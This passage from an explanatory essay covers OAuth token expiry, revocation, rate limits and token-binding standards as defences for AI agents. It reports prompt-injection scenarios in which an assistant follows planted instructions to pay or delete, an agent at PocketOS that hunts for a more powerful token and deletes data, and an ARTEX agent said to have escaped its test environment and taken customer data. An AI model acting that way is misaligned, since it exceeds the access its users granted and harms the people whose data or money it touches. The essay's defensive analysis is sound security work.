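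Agents increase the damage this weakness can do in two ways. One user may give the same vendor access to her mail, files, calendar and code, and a thief who gets all of these can combine them, as Composio's attacker did with mail and login links. Each connection may also allow more, because an agent needs to change things as well as read them to complete a task.

This is mostly inferred from how agents work. Blasco predicts that agents will widen the exposure, but he doesn't count connections per user. Material Security's comparison of AI applications with other software suggests the opposite about depth of access. But its measure would miss any difference in how many services each user connects, and it counted an application with one sensitive scope the same as an application with ten.

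### What limited the damage

Okta, which sells login systems, was a Drift customer, and the thieves had a token for its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that their attempts to use it failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept requests only from certain network addresses. Salesforce refused requests from anywhere else, even with a valid token. Unlike the other checks, the address check can distinguish a thief's request from the vendor's. Okta was also a customer of Gainsight, another vendor whose tokens thieves used in late 2025, and Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* says the company escaped that theft too.

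Few companies set address restrictions. According to CyberScoop, doing so is slow manual work and needs help from every vendor involved. Each vendor has to send its requests from a stable set of addresses and tell customers when those addresses change.

After its break-in, Composio limited existing API keys to the IP addresses each customer had used in the previous two weeks. Customers using a virtual private network, or whose addresses changed, then received errors even though their keys were valid. Composio told those without fixed addresses to create a new key with no restriction, which left them as exposed to theft as before.

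Address restrictions also fail if the thief can send requests from the vendor's own servers. Composio's attacker could run code on its servers, and Klue's intruder could run commands on Klue's. But Microsoft lists an outside address among those that queried Klue customers' Salesforce accounts, so a restriction would probably have blocked at least some of that theft. A more patient intruder could have sent the requests from Klue's servers instead. The Drift thieves made only a short burst of attempts against Okta, perhaps because they had hundreds of easier targets. Tying each token to a cryptographic key restricts its use more strictly, but an intruder inside the vendor's systems may be able to use the key too.

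Some organizations lost less data because they had connected fewer accounts or systems to the compromised service. The thieves who held Drift's email tokens could read only the Google Workspace accounts linked to Drift, not other accounts at the same company. LastPass, a password manager, lost contact details, sales records and support information through Klue. It had connected Klue to Salesforce and to Gong, a system for sales calls, and the thieves could not reach customers' password vaults from those systems.

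Quick detection also helped. Drift's tokens worked for nearly two weeks, while Salesforce's warning ended the Klue theft in about a day. But by then the intruder had already copied the records of Huntress and the others.

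## Do expiry and revocation stop harm at machine speed?

A shorter-lived token or an earlier warning might have saved some of the records that Klue's customers lost. How many depends on how fast software can copy records with a working token.

### A simple model

A misused token can expose only the records within its scope, and only as many of them as the service returns before the token stops working.

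```
records affected = the smaller of:
    (a) records the scope reaches
    (b) records per second × seconds until the token stops working
```

The token stops working when it expires, or earlier if somebody detects the misuse and revokes it. In the second case, the misuse can continue for as long as detection and revocation take.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's assistant can read 500,000 customer records. A thief with its token makes 10 calls a second and gets 200 records from each. That is 2,000 records a second, so the thief has all of them after 250 seconds. Shortening the token's life from 60 minutes to 5 would not protect any records, because 5 minutes is 300 seconds. Limiting the token to 500 records would cap the loss at 500, however long the token lasts.

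A person who opens one record every ten seconds gets through 360 an hour and would need about 58 days without a break to open them all. The table assumes a newly issued token that nobody renews or revokes.

| Token life | Software, 500,000 records in reach | Person, 500,000 records in reach | Software, 500 records in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 500,000 | 360 | 500 |
| 5 minutes | 500,000 | 30 | 500 |
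| 1 minute | 120,000 | 6 | 500 |

The result depends on the thief's speed. At one call a second, the thief would need almost 42 minutes to copy everything, and a five-minute token would limit the loss to 60,000 records. In general, expiry saves records only if the token's life is shorter than the number of records it can reach divided by the copying speed.

The assumed rate of ten calls a second is plausible. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026), a Japanese article on a Microsoft analysis, reports an automated campaign that peaked at 2,900 failed sign-ins a minute, or about 48 a second. But those attempts were spread over many organizations, and a single service might have slowed them down.

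The model suits the copying of data, but it is of little use for harm that takes a single call, such as the deletion at PocketOS or a $900 transfer to a stranger. Any token that lasts long enough to make the right payment could be used to make a wrong one in the same time.

### How long tokens last

Jones and Hardt recommended in 2012 that bearer tokens last an hour or less. Token lifetimes vary widely among large providers, and some issue access tokens with no expiry date.

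By default, each Microsoft access token lasts for a random period of 60 to 90 minutes. An administrator can shorten this to 10 minutes, which is still more than twice the 250 seconds in the illustration. Tokens from GitHub Apps, the newer of GitHub's two systems for connecting applications, expire after one or eight hours by default. The older system, OAuth apps, uses tokens that GitHub lists as "long-lived". According to Slack's *Using token rotation*, an access token never expires unless the developer has turned on token rotation, which replaces tokens regularly. The idle limit for Google in the table comes from Nango, a company that builds integrations.

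| Provider | Credential | Default life |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Access token | 60–90 minutes |
| Microsoft | Refresh token | Until revoked, or 90 days without use |
| Google | Refresh token | Until revoked, or six months without use; 7 days for most applications still in testing |
| GitHub | App installation token | 1 hour |
| GitHub | App user token | 8 hours |
| GitHub | App refresh token | 6 months |
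| GitHub | OAuth app token | Until revoked, or a year without use |
| GitHub | Personal access token | Until revoked, a date the user picks, or a year without use |
| GitHub | Deploy key, a fixed key for one repository | Until somebody deletes it |
| Slack | Access token without rotation | Never expires |
| Slack | Access token with rotation | 12 hours |
| Slack | Workflow token | 15 minutes, or the end of the workflow step if sooner |

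The deploy key and the personal access token do the job that an API key does elsewhere.

Slack's workflow token is the strictest in the table. Slack revokes it as soon as a step succeeds or fails, and nobody can renew it. But if the step took 15 minutes, the thief in the illustration would still have ample time.

Developers have reasons to avoid expiry. Slack warns them to test token rotation before using it in a live product, since an application that fails to renew its tokens in time stops working. They also can't turn rotation off once it's on. Microsoft says short-lived tokens can hurt performance because software has to replace them more often. Cutting a token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes means twelve times as many renewals.

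### Why a working agent simply renews

An agent with a refresh token can keep its access long after its first access token has expired. IETF's *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a draft proposal, pointed out that OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on whether refresh tokens expire. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that these tokens expire after a period without use, but leave the length of that period to the provider.

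A limit on idle time removes forgotten connections, which is useful when about half of a company's connected applications are idle, but it never affects an agent in regular use. An assistant that checks a mailbox every morning restarts Microsoft's 90-day limit each time it renews its token, so its access can continue for years. A thief who keeps using a stolen refresh token also restarts the limit. The refresh token can give the thief more access than the access token it renews. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that it represents the full access granted to the client, while each access token can carry less.

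Google expires refresh tokens after seven days for most applications that are in testing and open to outside users. Nango tells developers who run into this limit to ask their users to authorize again or to change the application's status to "Production". The second option is the obvious one for a product people are meant to rely on, and it removes the seven-day limit.

Google's cloud platform allows a stricter policy, under which an organization can require its users to log in again after a session of 1 to 24 hours. The policy also covers outside applications with access to the platform. Google warns that a long-running job on a server will then fail if it uses a person's credentials, since nobody is there to log in. An agent that works overnight will also stop when its access expires if nothing can extend that access.

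MCP is making token renewal more dependable. In *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance*, Dawson (2026) observed that major MCP clients, including Cursor and Claude, weren't explicitly requesting refresh tokens, partly because it was unclear whether the authorization server supported such requests. As a result, users might have to log in often. Under the accepted proposal, a client that can store refresh tokens safely may add the `offline_access` scope to its request if the authorization server lists it. The server can still refuse to issue a refresh token.

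#### When two parties hold the same refresh token

Refresh token rotation can expose a theft. With each renewal, the authorization server issues a new refresh token and cancels the old one. If a thief copies the assistant's refresh token and uses it first, the assistant will later present a token that has already been used. The server detects the reuse but can't determine which of the two is the thief, so it revokes the current token, and the user has to connect the assistant again.

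The server detects the theft only at the second renewal. If the assistant renews once an hour, the thief could have most of an hour before then, and in the illustration 250 seconds is enough to do the harm. Lodderstedt and colleagues require rotation, or a refresh token tied to a cryptographic key, only for "public" clients, which can't keep a secret. Software on a vendor's servers is normally not a public client.

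#### Changing the password

If a user suspects a theft, changing her password may not end the thief's access. OAuth's security advice allows a provider to revoke refresh tokens when a password changes, but doesn't require it. According to Nango, Google revokes them if they include Gmail scopes.

The Hacker News reports that a phishing campaign called EvilTokens compromised more than 340 organizations using Microsoft 365 within five weeks in early 2026. Victims typed a code into a genuine Microsoft page, which gave the attackers refresh tokens that lasted for weeks or months and survived password resets. The article is a partner contribution that promotes a security product, so its figures deserve some caution, but the mechanism is credible because the attackers never had the password.

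### How fast do attackers move?

In November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers using ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents plan and carry out security tests. The attackers had it search GitHub for secrets that OAuth applications use to identify themselves. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) gives the timing of one case:

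1. An agent searched public code on GitHub and found an application's secret.
2. It used the secret to sign in to Microsoft's identity system as that application.
3. Five minutes after the search began, it started taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies keep passwords and keys.
4. A batch of its requests failed because they named the wrong version of the programming interface. About 28 seconds later, it succeeded with the right one.

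An access token that expired after five minutes would not have prevented this. The agent signed in partway through the five minutes, so the token would still have been valid when the theft began. The agent could also have used the secret to get another token.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) rightly stresses that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. Other reported times are longer. An FBI alert said some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) cites a case from Google's researchers in which attackers with a compromised account gained deep access to a system in 15 minutes. People chose to publish all of these cases, probably in part because they were fast. In a campaign against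 more than 200 organizations, a human operator still steered the agents at key points, and the security company CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine of them.

Typical attack speeds remain unknown, but defenders can't count on having an hour. Detection often takes much longer. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* mentions a case involving the security company Barracuda, where an attack that began with an unused cloud key compromised about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it. Drift's tokens worked for 12 days after the first known theft.

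WorkOS, which makes login software for developers, might not have found a breach of its data if a researcher hadn't reported it. The researcher was evaluating an AI agent, ARTEX, when it escaped its test environment and took customer data from one of WorkOS's internal sales tools. The tool accepted a predictable credential intended for developers' own machines. Monitoring didn't flag the activity, and nothing limited how much data the agent could extract. The researcher also deleted the data.

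#### Where expiry does help

Expiry works much better when a long time passes before anyone uses a leaked credential. In January 2026, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, retested secrets it had found in public code and confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% still worked. Even a one-year limit would have made those secrets useless to anyone who found them in 2026.

Such old secrets matter more now that agents search for them. In a controlled test, GitGuardian pointed a version of ARTEX at a repository containing nine planted credentials, including one that a developer had apparently deleted in the next revision. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It started looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when told only to do a general security assessment. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test measured discovery and not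 theft.

Expiry can therefore prevent a theft from starting after the token expires. Once a theft has started, a token that lasts only minutes may still expire too late to limit it.

### What has to happen for revocation to work

Revocation could in principle stop a theft at any point, but someone first has to notice the misuse and work out which credentials to cancel. The authorization server then has to cancel them, and the cancellation has to reach each service.

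Revocation takes effect slowly when services verify tokens locally. If the user disconnects her assistant from the bank at 10:05 and its access token expires at 11:00, the bank keeps accepting the token for 55 minutes. Microsoft describes the same delay when a company disables an employee's account. This is a strong argument for short-lived access tokens, because a token's lifetime limits how long such a service can keep accepting it after it is revoked.

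Introspection avoids this delay unless the bank reuses stored replies. In the illustration, reusing a reply for one minute could release another 120,000 records.

#### Continuous access evaluation

Microsoft offers a third arrangement, continuous access evaluation. If the client and the service both support it, an access token can last 24 to 28 hours, but Microsoft cancels the token in near real time after a critical event, such as an administrator disabling the account or the user changing her password. For a departing employee, this is clearly better than waiting up to 90 minutes.

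Continuous access evaluation does less for a misused agent. It responds to events such as a disabled account or a changed password, and neither occurs when the assistant follows a stranger's instructions. It shortens the time between detecting a problem and stopping it, but somebody still has to notice the misuse, which is the slow part. Until then, an access token stolen without its refresh token could work for a day instead of an hour or so, unless another control stops it.

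#### Connections that won't close

Composio learned after its breach that revocation can fail in many ways. Deleting a connection in its product doesn't guarantee that the token stops working at the service that issued it, such as Google or GitHub. To cancel the token, a customer has to use a separate function that sends a revocation request to that service.

Even then, Composio could not revoke some connections, which it put at under 5%. That could be up to 85,000 connections if the percentage refers to its roughly 1.7 million active ones. Google, for example, returns "token is not revocable" for some applications that a company's administrator has approved for everyone, and for applications whose registration has been deleted or disabled, even though the token still validates. A developer who deletes an application's registration while cleaning up may therefore make its remaining tokens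 harder to cancel. For administrator-approved applications, the customer's administrator has to remove the application in Google's console.

Composio also did not control most API keys, so users had to replace them at each provider. Composio asked over 50 providers to flag or revoke them because it could not directly reach some of the credentials' owners.

GitHub gives an organization's owners only partial control over members' personal access tokens. Owners can't see or delete an individual member's older-style token, though they can block all such tokens from the organization. They can revoke the newer, fine-grained tokens, but any SSH keys (another kind of login credential) created with a revoked token continue to work. A thief who created an SSH key before the token was revoked would therefore still have access.

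Attackers who get enough access often create new credentials of this sort. @IT reports a case in which an attacker added credentials to an application and gave the application the highest administrative role. Cancelling the original secret would not have removed the new credentials or the role. GitGuardian advises companies to look for new keys, accounts and roles after replacing a leaked credential.

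#### Why people hesitate

Revocation also disrupts legitimate users. GitHub lets the owners of large enterprise accounts cancel credentials in bulk during a major incident. It warns that this will probably break automated work and that restoring everything could take months, so an owner who isn't sure that a theft has happened has good reason to wait.

Composio revoked its highest-risk API keys on 23 May, possibly interrupting customers' live products, and began deleting all the other old keys at 11 p.m. that day. The deletion began almost 62 hours after the end of the period for which Composio told customers to check their GitHub activity. The delay gave customers time to switch keys, but it would also have given anyone who had taken a key more time to use it.

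Sometimes nobody replaces stolen credentials. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026), researchers believe that attackers stole Microsoft credentials in May 2026, used them to publish malicious packages, and used them again a month later against 73 Microsoft repositories. People had noticed the first attack and removed the packages, but Microsoft had apparently never replaced the credentials. Microsoft has not confirmed this account.

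GitHub reduces the delay by automatically revoking its own tokens when somebody publishes them in a public repository. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* explains that anyone who finds a leaked GitHub token elsewhere can also submit it for immediate revocation, without logging in or proving ownership. This is sensible because a person who has the token could do far worse with it than revoke it. But GitHub can revoke only credentials it issued, so a database password leaked in the same file works until its owner changes it.

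### Rate limits

A service can also reduce the speed in the model. Suppose it limits the assistant in the illustration to reading 100 records a minute. A thief then gets 500 records in five minutes and 6,000 in an hour, and needs almost three and a half days to copy all 500,000. Short token lives and quick detection become useful again, because they can take effect before all the records are copied.

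They have to work together, though, because if the thief can renew the token, the limit only allows more time to detect the theft. At this rate, a thief would take 144,000 records in about a day, the length of the Klue theft, and everything in 12 days, the length of the Drift theft.

A limit on the number of calls does little if a single call can export 50,000 records, so the service should count records. It should keep one count for each combination of user and application, because a limit on each token would reset every time the thief obtained a new one.

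The main drawback of a rate limit is that it also restricts legitimate bulk work. A nightly report that reads every customer record can't run under a limit of 100 records a minute. The company could exempt the report, but its credential would then be the most valuable one to steal. A personal assistant is easier to limit because few of its tasks need thousands of records, though a request such as "summarize every complaint we received this year" might. The service could let the user approve a temporary increase, but this would add another prompt.

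A patient attacker can stay below any limit high enough to allow normal work. For now, tools like ARTEX tend to be fast rather than stealthy, which makes them easier to catch, but Google's researchers expect stealthier autonomous attacks within three to six months. Limits on volume also can't stop a single wrong payment, deletion, or password theft.

### Delaying the action

For those, a service can wait before it acts. The bank might hold any first payment to a new payee for 30 minutes and notify the user, who could cancel the $900 transfer to R. Vale before the money left. Railway's 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes is similar, except that the data becomes unavailable at once. A delay prevents the loss if somebody notices and cancels before it ends, so it should last longer than detection usually takes.

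The notice needs to reach the user by a route the agent doesn't control. An assistant that can delete mail could remove the bank's warning, either by following a stranger's hidden instructions or while tidying the inbox. A message to the user's phone would be safer.

Delays suit payments, deletions and changes to permissions, where a few minutes or hours often don't matter. They are much less practical for reading data. If the mail provider held each search for ten minutes, a task with 20 searches in sequence would take more than three hours. The provider could delay only large exports, which people seldom need immediately. Even delaying payments can cause problems for the user. A deposit that must arrive by noon may come too late, and the assistant can't report that a job is finished while the transfer is pending. If she receives many notices about payments she wanted, she may also stop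 reading the notices.

A service could avoid some of these drawbacks by slowing down only suspicious callers. According to @IT, Microsoft recommends "tarpits", which delay responses to an attacker's software, along with decoy systems and credentials. Microsoft found that these measures reduced attack traffic and gave accurate warnings. But it is hard to choose which callers to slow, because a request with a valid token usually looks normal.

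A decoy credential avoids this problem because no legitimate task requires it, so any attempt to use it is a reason to investigate. It could also catch an agent that misuses credentials without an attacker's involvement. The agent at PocketOS searched for a token and used the one it found. If it had tried a decoy first, the call would have failed and the company would have received a warning. But the agent might have kept looking and found the real token a few seconds later, so the warning would have needed to trigger an automatic block.

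## How much do narrower and shorter-lived tokens help?

Delays and decoys work around a token that allows too much. OAuth also has extensions that limit the token itself, and four of them became standards between 2020 and 2023. Most of the extensions protect against outsiders who get hold of a token, but do much less to stop an agent from misusing its own.

### A token for one service

Suppose an assistant reads from a user's calendar service and contacts service, which share an authorization server. If one access token works at both, an attacker who breaks into the calendar service can use the tokens it receives to download people's contacts.

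*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) describes how to prevent this. When the client asks for a token, it names the service it wants to call, as MCP already requires, and the authorization server puts that service in the token's audience field. The contacts service then rejects a token issued for the calendar service.

Only the access token becomes narrower. Anyone who can use the refresh token, whether the assistant or a thief, can still get an access token for the contacts.

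### A token that needs a key

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties a token to a cryptographic key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out these steps:

1. The assistant's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
2. When it asks for a token, it signs a short proof with the private key. The authorization server ties the token to the matching public key.
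3. The software signs a new proof for every request to the bank. The proof covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token.
4. The bank checks the signature and confirms that the key is the one tied to the token.

The bank refuses a request from a thief who has copied only the token, because the thief can't sign a proof. But a thief who can run code inside the client can make it sign anything. Fett and colleagues make this point about web browsers, and it applies equally to a vendor's servers, such as Composio's.

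DPoP doesn't stop an assistant from paying the wrong person, because the assistant's own software holds the key. The basic proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, which in the bank example contains the payee and the amount.

### A token that names the user and the agent

When an assistant reaches the bank through an MCP server, the server needs its own token for the bank. It can get one through token exchange, by sending the token it received to the authorization server and asking for a new one. The new token can have a narrower scope and a shorter life. In the main example in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, the new token lasts 60 seconds.

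The new token may identify only the user, in which case the bank can't tell that software is acting for her. Or it may also contain an `act` field, which identifies the software:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-48213",
  "aud": "api.bank.example",
  "scope": "transfers:write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "bank-mcp-server",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant-app" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the MCP server making the request, and the inner one identifies the assistant that called the server. Of the two, the bank may use only the outer one when deciding whether to allow a request. The inner one is for information, so it is mainly useful in logs. Even that use depends on everyone filling in the field the same way, and McGuinness (2026) notes in the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards don't define a consistent way to do so.

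Token exchange doesn't cancel the original token, and revoking the original doesn't automatically revoke the new one. This hardly matters if the new token lasts a minute but could matter a good deal if it lasts a day.

### A token for one payment

Rich Authorization Requests can limit a token to a single payment. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, use the example of a 123.50 euro payment to "Merchant A", complete with the merchant's account number. The authorization server and the bank enforce these details together. For the payment to Bob, the request might contain:

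```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "100.00" },
  "creditorName": "Bob"
}
```

The bank would then refuse to send $900 to R. Vale with this token, whoever made the request. But the assistant fills in the details after reading the mailbox. If it has already followed the stranger's instructions, it will ask the user to approve $900 to R. Vale, and she has to notice that something is wrong. She probably would in this case, but a payment of $100 to a thief's account under the name "Bob" would be much easier to miss.

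These requests also take work to support. Each service defines its own fields, and no standard way exists to compare two requests, so the authorization server needs custom rules to check whether a client is requesting more than the user approved. It's also easy to request too much by accident. A single entry that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" covers all four combinations, so a client that needs only to read contacts and change photos has to send two entries.

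A client must also know in advance which fields a service accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for software to look them up, which the standard doesn't provide. A company that integrates with one bank can read the bank's documentation, but a general-purpose assistant may connect to a service its developers have never seen.

### A credential for one task

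Slack already has a credential for a single job, a workflow token that stops working when a workflow step ends. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), another draft, would tie an agent's access tokens to a specific task and a declared purpose.

A credential for a single task needs to specify much more than a scope such as "read files". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the task's purpose, the permitted recipients, the relevant documents, the number of calls and expiry when the task is complete. For example, an assistant paying Bob might get permission to read messages from him and make one transfer to his account, and lose both permissions when the transfer goes through.

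Tokens that expire when a task ends suit agents better than tokens with a fixed lifetime. A five-minute token can run out in the middle of a long search, yet stay valid for almost five minutes after a two-second payment. But somebody has to report that the task is over, which Slack can do because it runs the workflow. The bank can't see when the assistant has finished, and a manipulated assistant could withhold the report, so the credential still needs a time limit as a fallback.

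A narrow credential also gives limited protection if the agent can get the refresh token behind it. One solution is to keep the powerful credentials out of the agent's reach. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent work, describes designs in which a separate "custodian" holds them, checks each grant and carries out the matching operation itself. Fernandes and colleagues' phone program, which kept the broad credential and handed out narrow ones, was an early version of this idea.

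The table sets these tools against four ways in which access goes wrong.

| Tool | Agent error | Injection | Theft | Forgotten grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience restriction | No help within the named service | No help within the named service | A token taken from one service fails at the others | No help |
| Key-bound token (DPoP) | No help | No help | Stops a copied token, unless the thief can also use the key | The grant stays open, but a copied token needs the key |
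| Token exchange | Helps if the new token is narrower, and can record which software acted | Same as for agent error | Can limit what a stolen token does and for how long | The new token expires, but the original grant remains |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Stops a payment that differs from the approved one | Stops it too, unless the user approves false details | The thief can make only the approved payment | Little to misuse if the approval covers one payment |
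| Single-task credential | Stops actions outside the task | Stops actions outside the task | Works only for the task and until it ends | Nothing remains once the task ends |

### Testing broad and narrow tokens on the same request

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how much harm a narrow token prevents when a model follows planted instructions. Simply running an agent once with each kind of token can mislead, because language models vary from run to run. The agent might try to delete a file in one run and read it in the next, and the token would get credit for the difference. Hagverdiyev therefore had the model choose a request once and sent that same request to the service with each kind of token:

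1. The model received a task, such as summarizing `report.txt` without changing it, and chose a call to get the file.
2. The result included a planted instruction, for example to delete the file.
3. The model chose its next request, which the software recorded.
4. The software replayed this request under four conditions, resetting the data before each.
5. If the service refused, the model saw the refusal and could choose one more step.

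The broad token was valid and meant for the service but had no limits on actions or resources. The scoped token listed the permitted actions and resources, such as reading `report.txt`. The third condition added DPoP to these limits, and the fourth instead added Open Policy Agent, a separate program that decides for the service whether to allow a request.

The test used 128 hand-written scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. The planted text was meant to make the model destroy or disclose data, cause an outside effect such as sending an email, or gain more authority. Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, ran each scenario ten times. The last column of the table gives the results for the plain scoped token.

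| Model | Valid choices after the attack | Outside the task's permissions | Harmful actions, broad token | Harmful actions, all scoped conditions | Safe next step after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 | 595 of 636 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 | 484 of 522 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 | 491 of 629 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 | 83 of 154 |
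| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 | 113 of 113 |

In total, the models made 2,054 requests outside their permissions, and the service carried out 1,649 of them with the broad token. The other 405 failed for unrelated reasons. One, from Llama 3.1, was for a calendar that didn't exist.

The zeros are unsurprising given how the study counts harm. An action is harmful if it falls outside the task's permissions and the service carries it out. A service that enforces those permissions never carries out such an action, so the count must be zero unless the code is faulty. Hagverdiyev acknowledges that zero is the expected result. The broad-token figures are more informative because they show that about 80% of the bad choices would have taken effect if the token had been the only check.

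The scoped token also blocked no permitted request in 2,463 attempts. But Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions by hand to fit each task, and permissions guessed in advance would probably have blocked some useful work.

#### After a refusal

With the plain scoped token, the models took a safe next step after 86% of refusals, and none of the recovery attempts did harm. A safe step was either a permitted call that succeeded or no call at all. In the file-deletion example, Gemma stopped, which counts as safe even though the user may never have got her summary. The experiment didn't measure whether the models finished their tasks.

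These agents also had no other credentials to find. PocketOS's agent hit an obstacle and searched for a more powerful token. Giving an agent a narrow token can't prevent that if a broad one is stored in a file it can read.

The checks took little time. Median response times ranged from 2.00 to 2.10 milliseconds across the models with the broad token, 1.85 to 2.03 with the scoped token, 1.31 to 1.76 with DPoP and 14.41 to 24.42 with Open Policy Agent. DPoP only appears faster than the broad token because the test service checked the scope before it verified the proof, and a refused request takes a different path from a successful one. The figures come from one local machine and exclude the time needed to issue tokens.

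#### Six tasks from another benchmark

Hagverdiyev repeated the comparison on three banking tasks and three calendar lookup tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that scores agents separately on usefulness and resistance to attacks. When the tasks included planted instructions, the benchmark recorded a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and none of 24 with the scoped one.

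The model, Llama 3.2 3B, failed most runs even without an attack, completing the task in only 9 of 24 with either token. Under attack, it completed the task in 5 of 24 runs with the broad token and 6 of 24 with the scoped one. A third of all runs ended with an invalid response, and some never reached the planted text. The result agrees with the main experiment, but a model that fails this often is a poor test of whether narrow tokens interfere with useful work.

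### Why the key and the policy engine made no difference

DPoP and Open Policy Agent did no better than the plain scoped token in this experiment, and they couldn't have, because the scope check had already reduced harmful actions to zero.

They would not have helped much without it either. Every request came from the legitimate client, which held the right key, so DPoP would have accepted deletions as well as reads. Open Policy Agent applied the same list of permitted actions and resources as the scoped token, so it reached the same decisions.

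DPoP and policy engines both have uses that the experiment didn't include. In a separate set of tests, the DPoP service correctly handled all eight cases, including a stolen token used without its key and a replayed proof. A policy engine can also apply rules that don't fit in a token, such as a monthly spending limit. A company worried mainly about thefts like the one at Klue might reasonably put DPoP first, while one worried about its agent's judgement should start by narrowing the scope of its tokens.

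The benefit of narrower tokens for more capable models is unknown. Hagverdiyev also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. In 487 valid choices after planted instructions, neither model made a request outside its permissions, so the narrow token had nothing to block. The planted instructions were simple, and determined attackers can write more effective ones. The 8.9% to 37.8% range comes from small models facing crude attacks, so it is not a forecast for the assistants most people use.

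### What a narrow token still allows

In one of Hagverdiyev's early trials, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice. The scoped token allowed the payment and did not record that the bill had already been paid. A limit of one payment would have prevented the second. A later trial included such limits, but the agent never reached one, so the trial doesn't show how well they work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a history and a budget for each session, which could also catch actions that are harmful only in combination.

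An agent can also do harm by putting the wrong content in a permitted action. An assistant that may email Bob can send him the user's medical records. The narrowest scope for paying Bob may still be "make transfers", which also covers a $900 transfer to R. Vale. To stop that payment, the permission has to name the payee, or the service has to check each call's details against the task.

#### When there is no smallest permission

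Some tasks have no single narrowest permission to choose. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested this using Microsoft's and Google's tables of the functions each permission allows. On Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to Microsoft 365 data, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had no single smallest grant, because at least two grants were sufficient and each allowed something the other didn't. On Google's services, the share was 3.2%.

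For example, software can read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, with either of two scopes:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Functions opened | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Functions that change something, by Xu's count | 144 | 61 |

The principle of "least privilege" doesn't determine which scope to choose. A company might choose the first if it fears leaks, because that scope gives access to less, or the second if it fears damage, because that scope allows fewer changes.

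Official ratings often don't distinguish broad permissions from narrow ones. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4. One task on Microsoft Graph can be done with either a permission that opens 355 endpoints or one that opens 11, and Microsoft rates both 4.

Xu generated the tasks by grouping related functions in the tables, so these percentages don't show how often a working agent faces such a choice. But the difference between the options can be large. For example, either of two grants is enough to edit a message in Microsoft Teams, but one has 44 times the reach of the other.

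Six frontier models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions that offered both minimal and larger ones. In 22.1% of those decisions, though, they picked a grant that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk. In a related test, telling the models how many functions each grant gave access to raised how often they chose the narrowest one from 54.6% to 79.9%, so missing information expl ains some of their broader choices.

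Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. An administrator could make good use of them, but it is unreasonable to expect an ordinary user to compare 286 functions with 565. Providers could also add permissions that fall between the existing ones, which would remove many of these conflicts but make the list of scopes longer.

### Can software choose the scopes?

If nobody can write permissions by hand for every request, software might derive them from the request. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which a trusted program captures the user's words and passes them to the authorization server, so the agent can't gain more access by misreporting what the user wanted. When the agent asks for a tool, a language model at the server judges whether the tool fits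 the task.

El Helou and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on tasks built from 12 real MCP servers. Accuracy was 96% for tasks that needed one tool, 86% for two and 72% for three. Most of the decline came from the model refusing tools the task needed. With three tools, it approved only 57% of the needed ones, and a task can fail if any one of its tools is missing. If the errors were independent, about 81% of three-tool tasks would lose at least one tool. They report a combined rate of 78%.

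GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better. The wording of the task also mattered. On a second set of tasks, which mostly spelled out each step, the same model approved 86% of the needed tools. But people rarely spell out the steps when they write to an assistant. They might write "Pay Bob what I owe him" without mentioning that the assistant needs to search a mailbox and open a message.

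In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) had language models predict all the permissions a task would need before the agent started. The test used 100 invented office tasks and 15 permissions. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small model that a company can run itself, and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only six examples.

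| Method | Too little access | Too much access |
|---|---|---|
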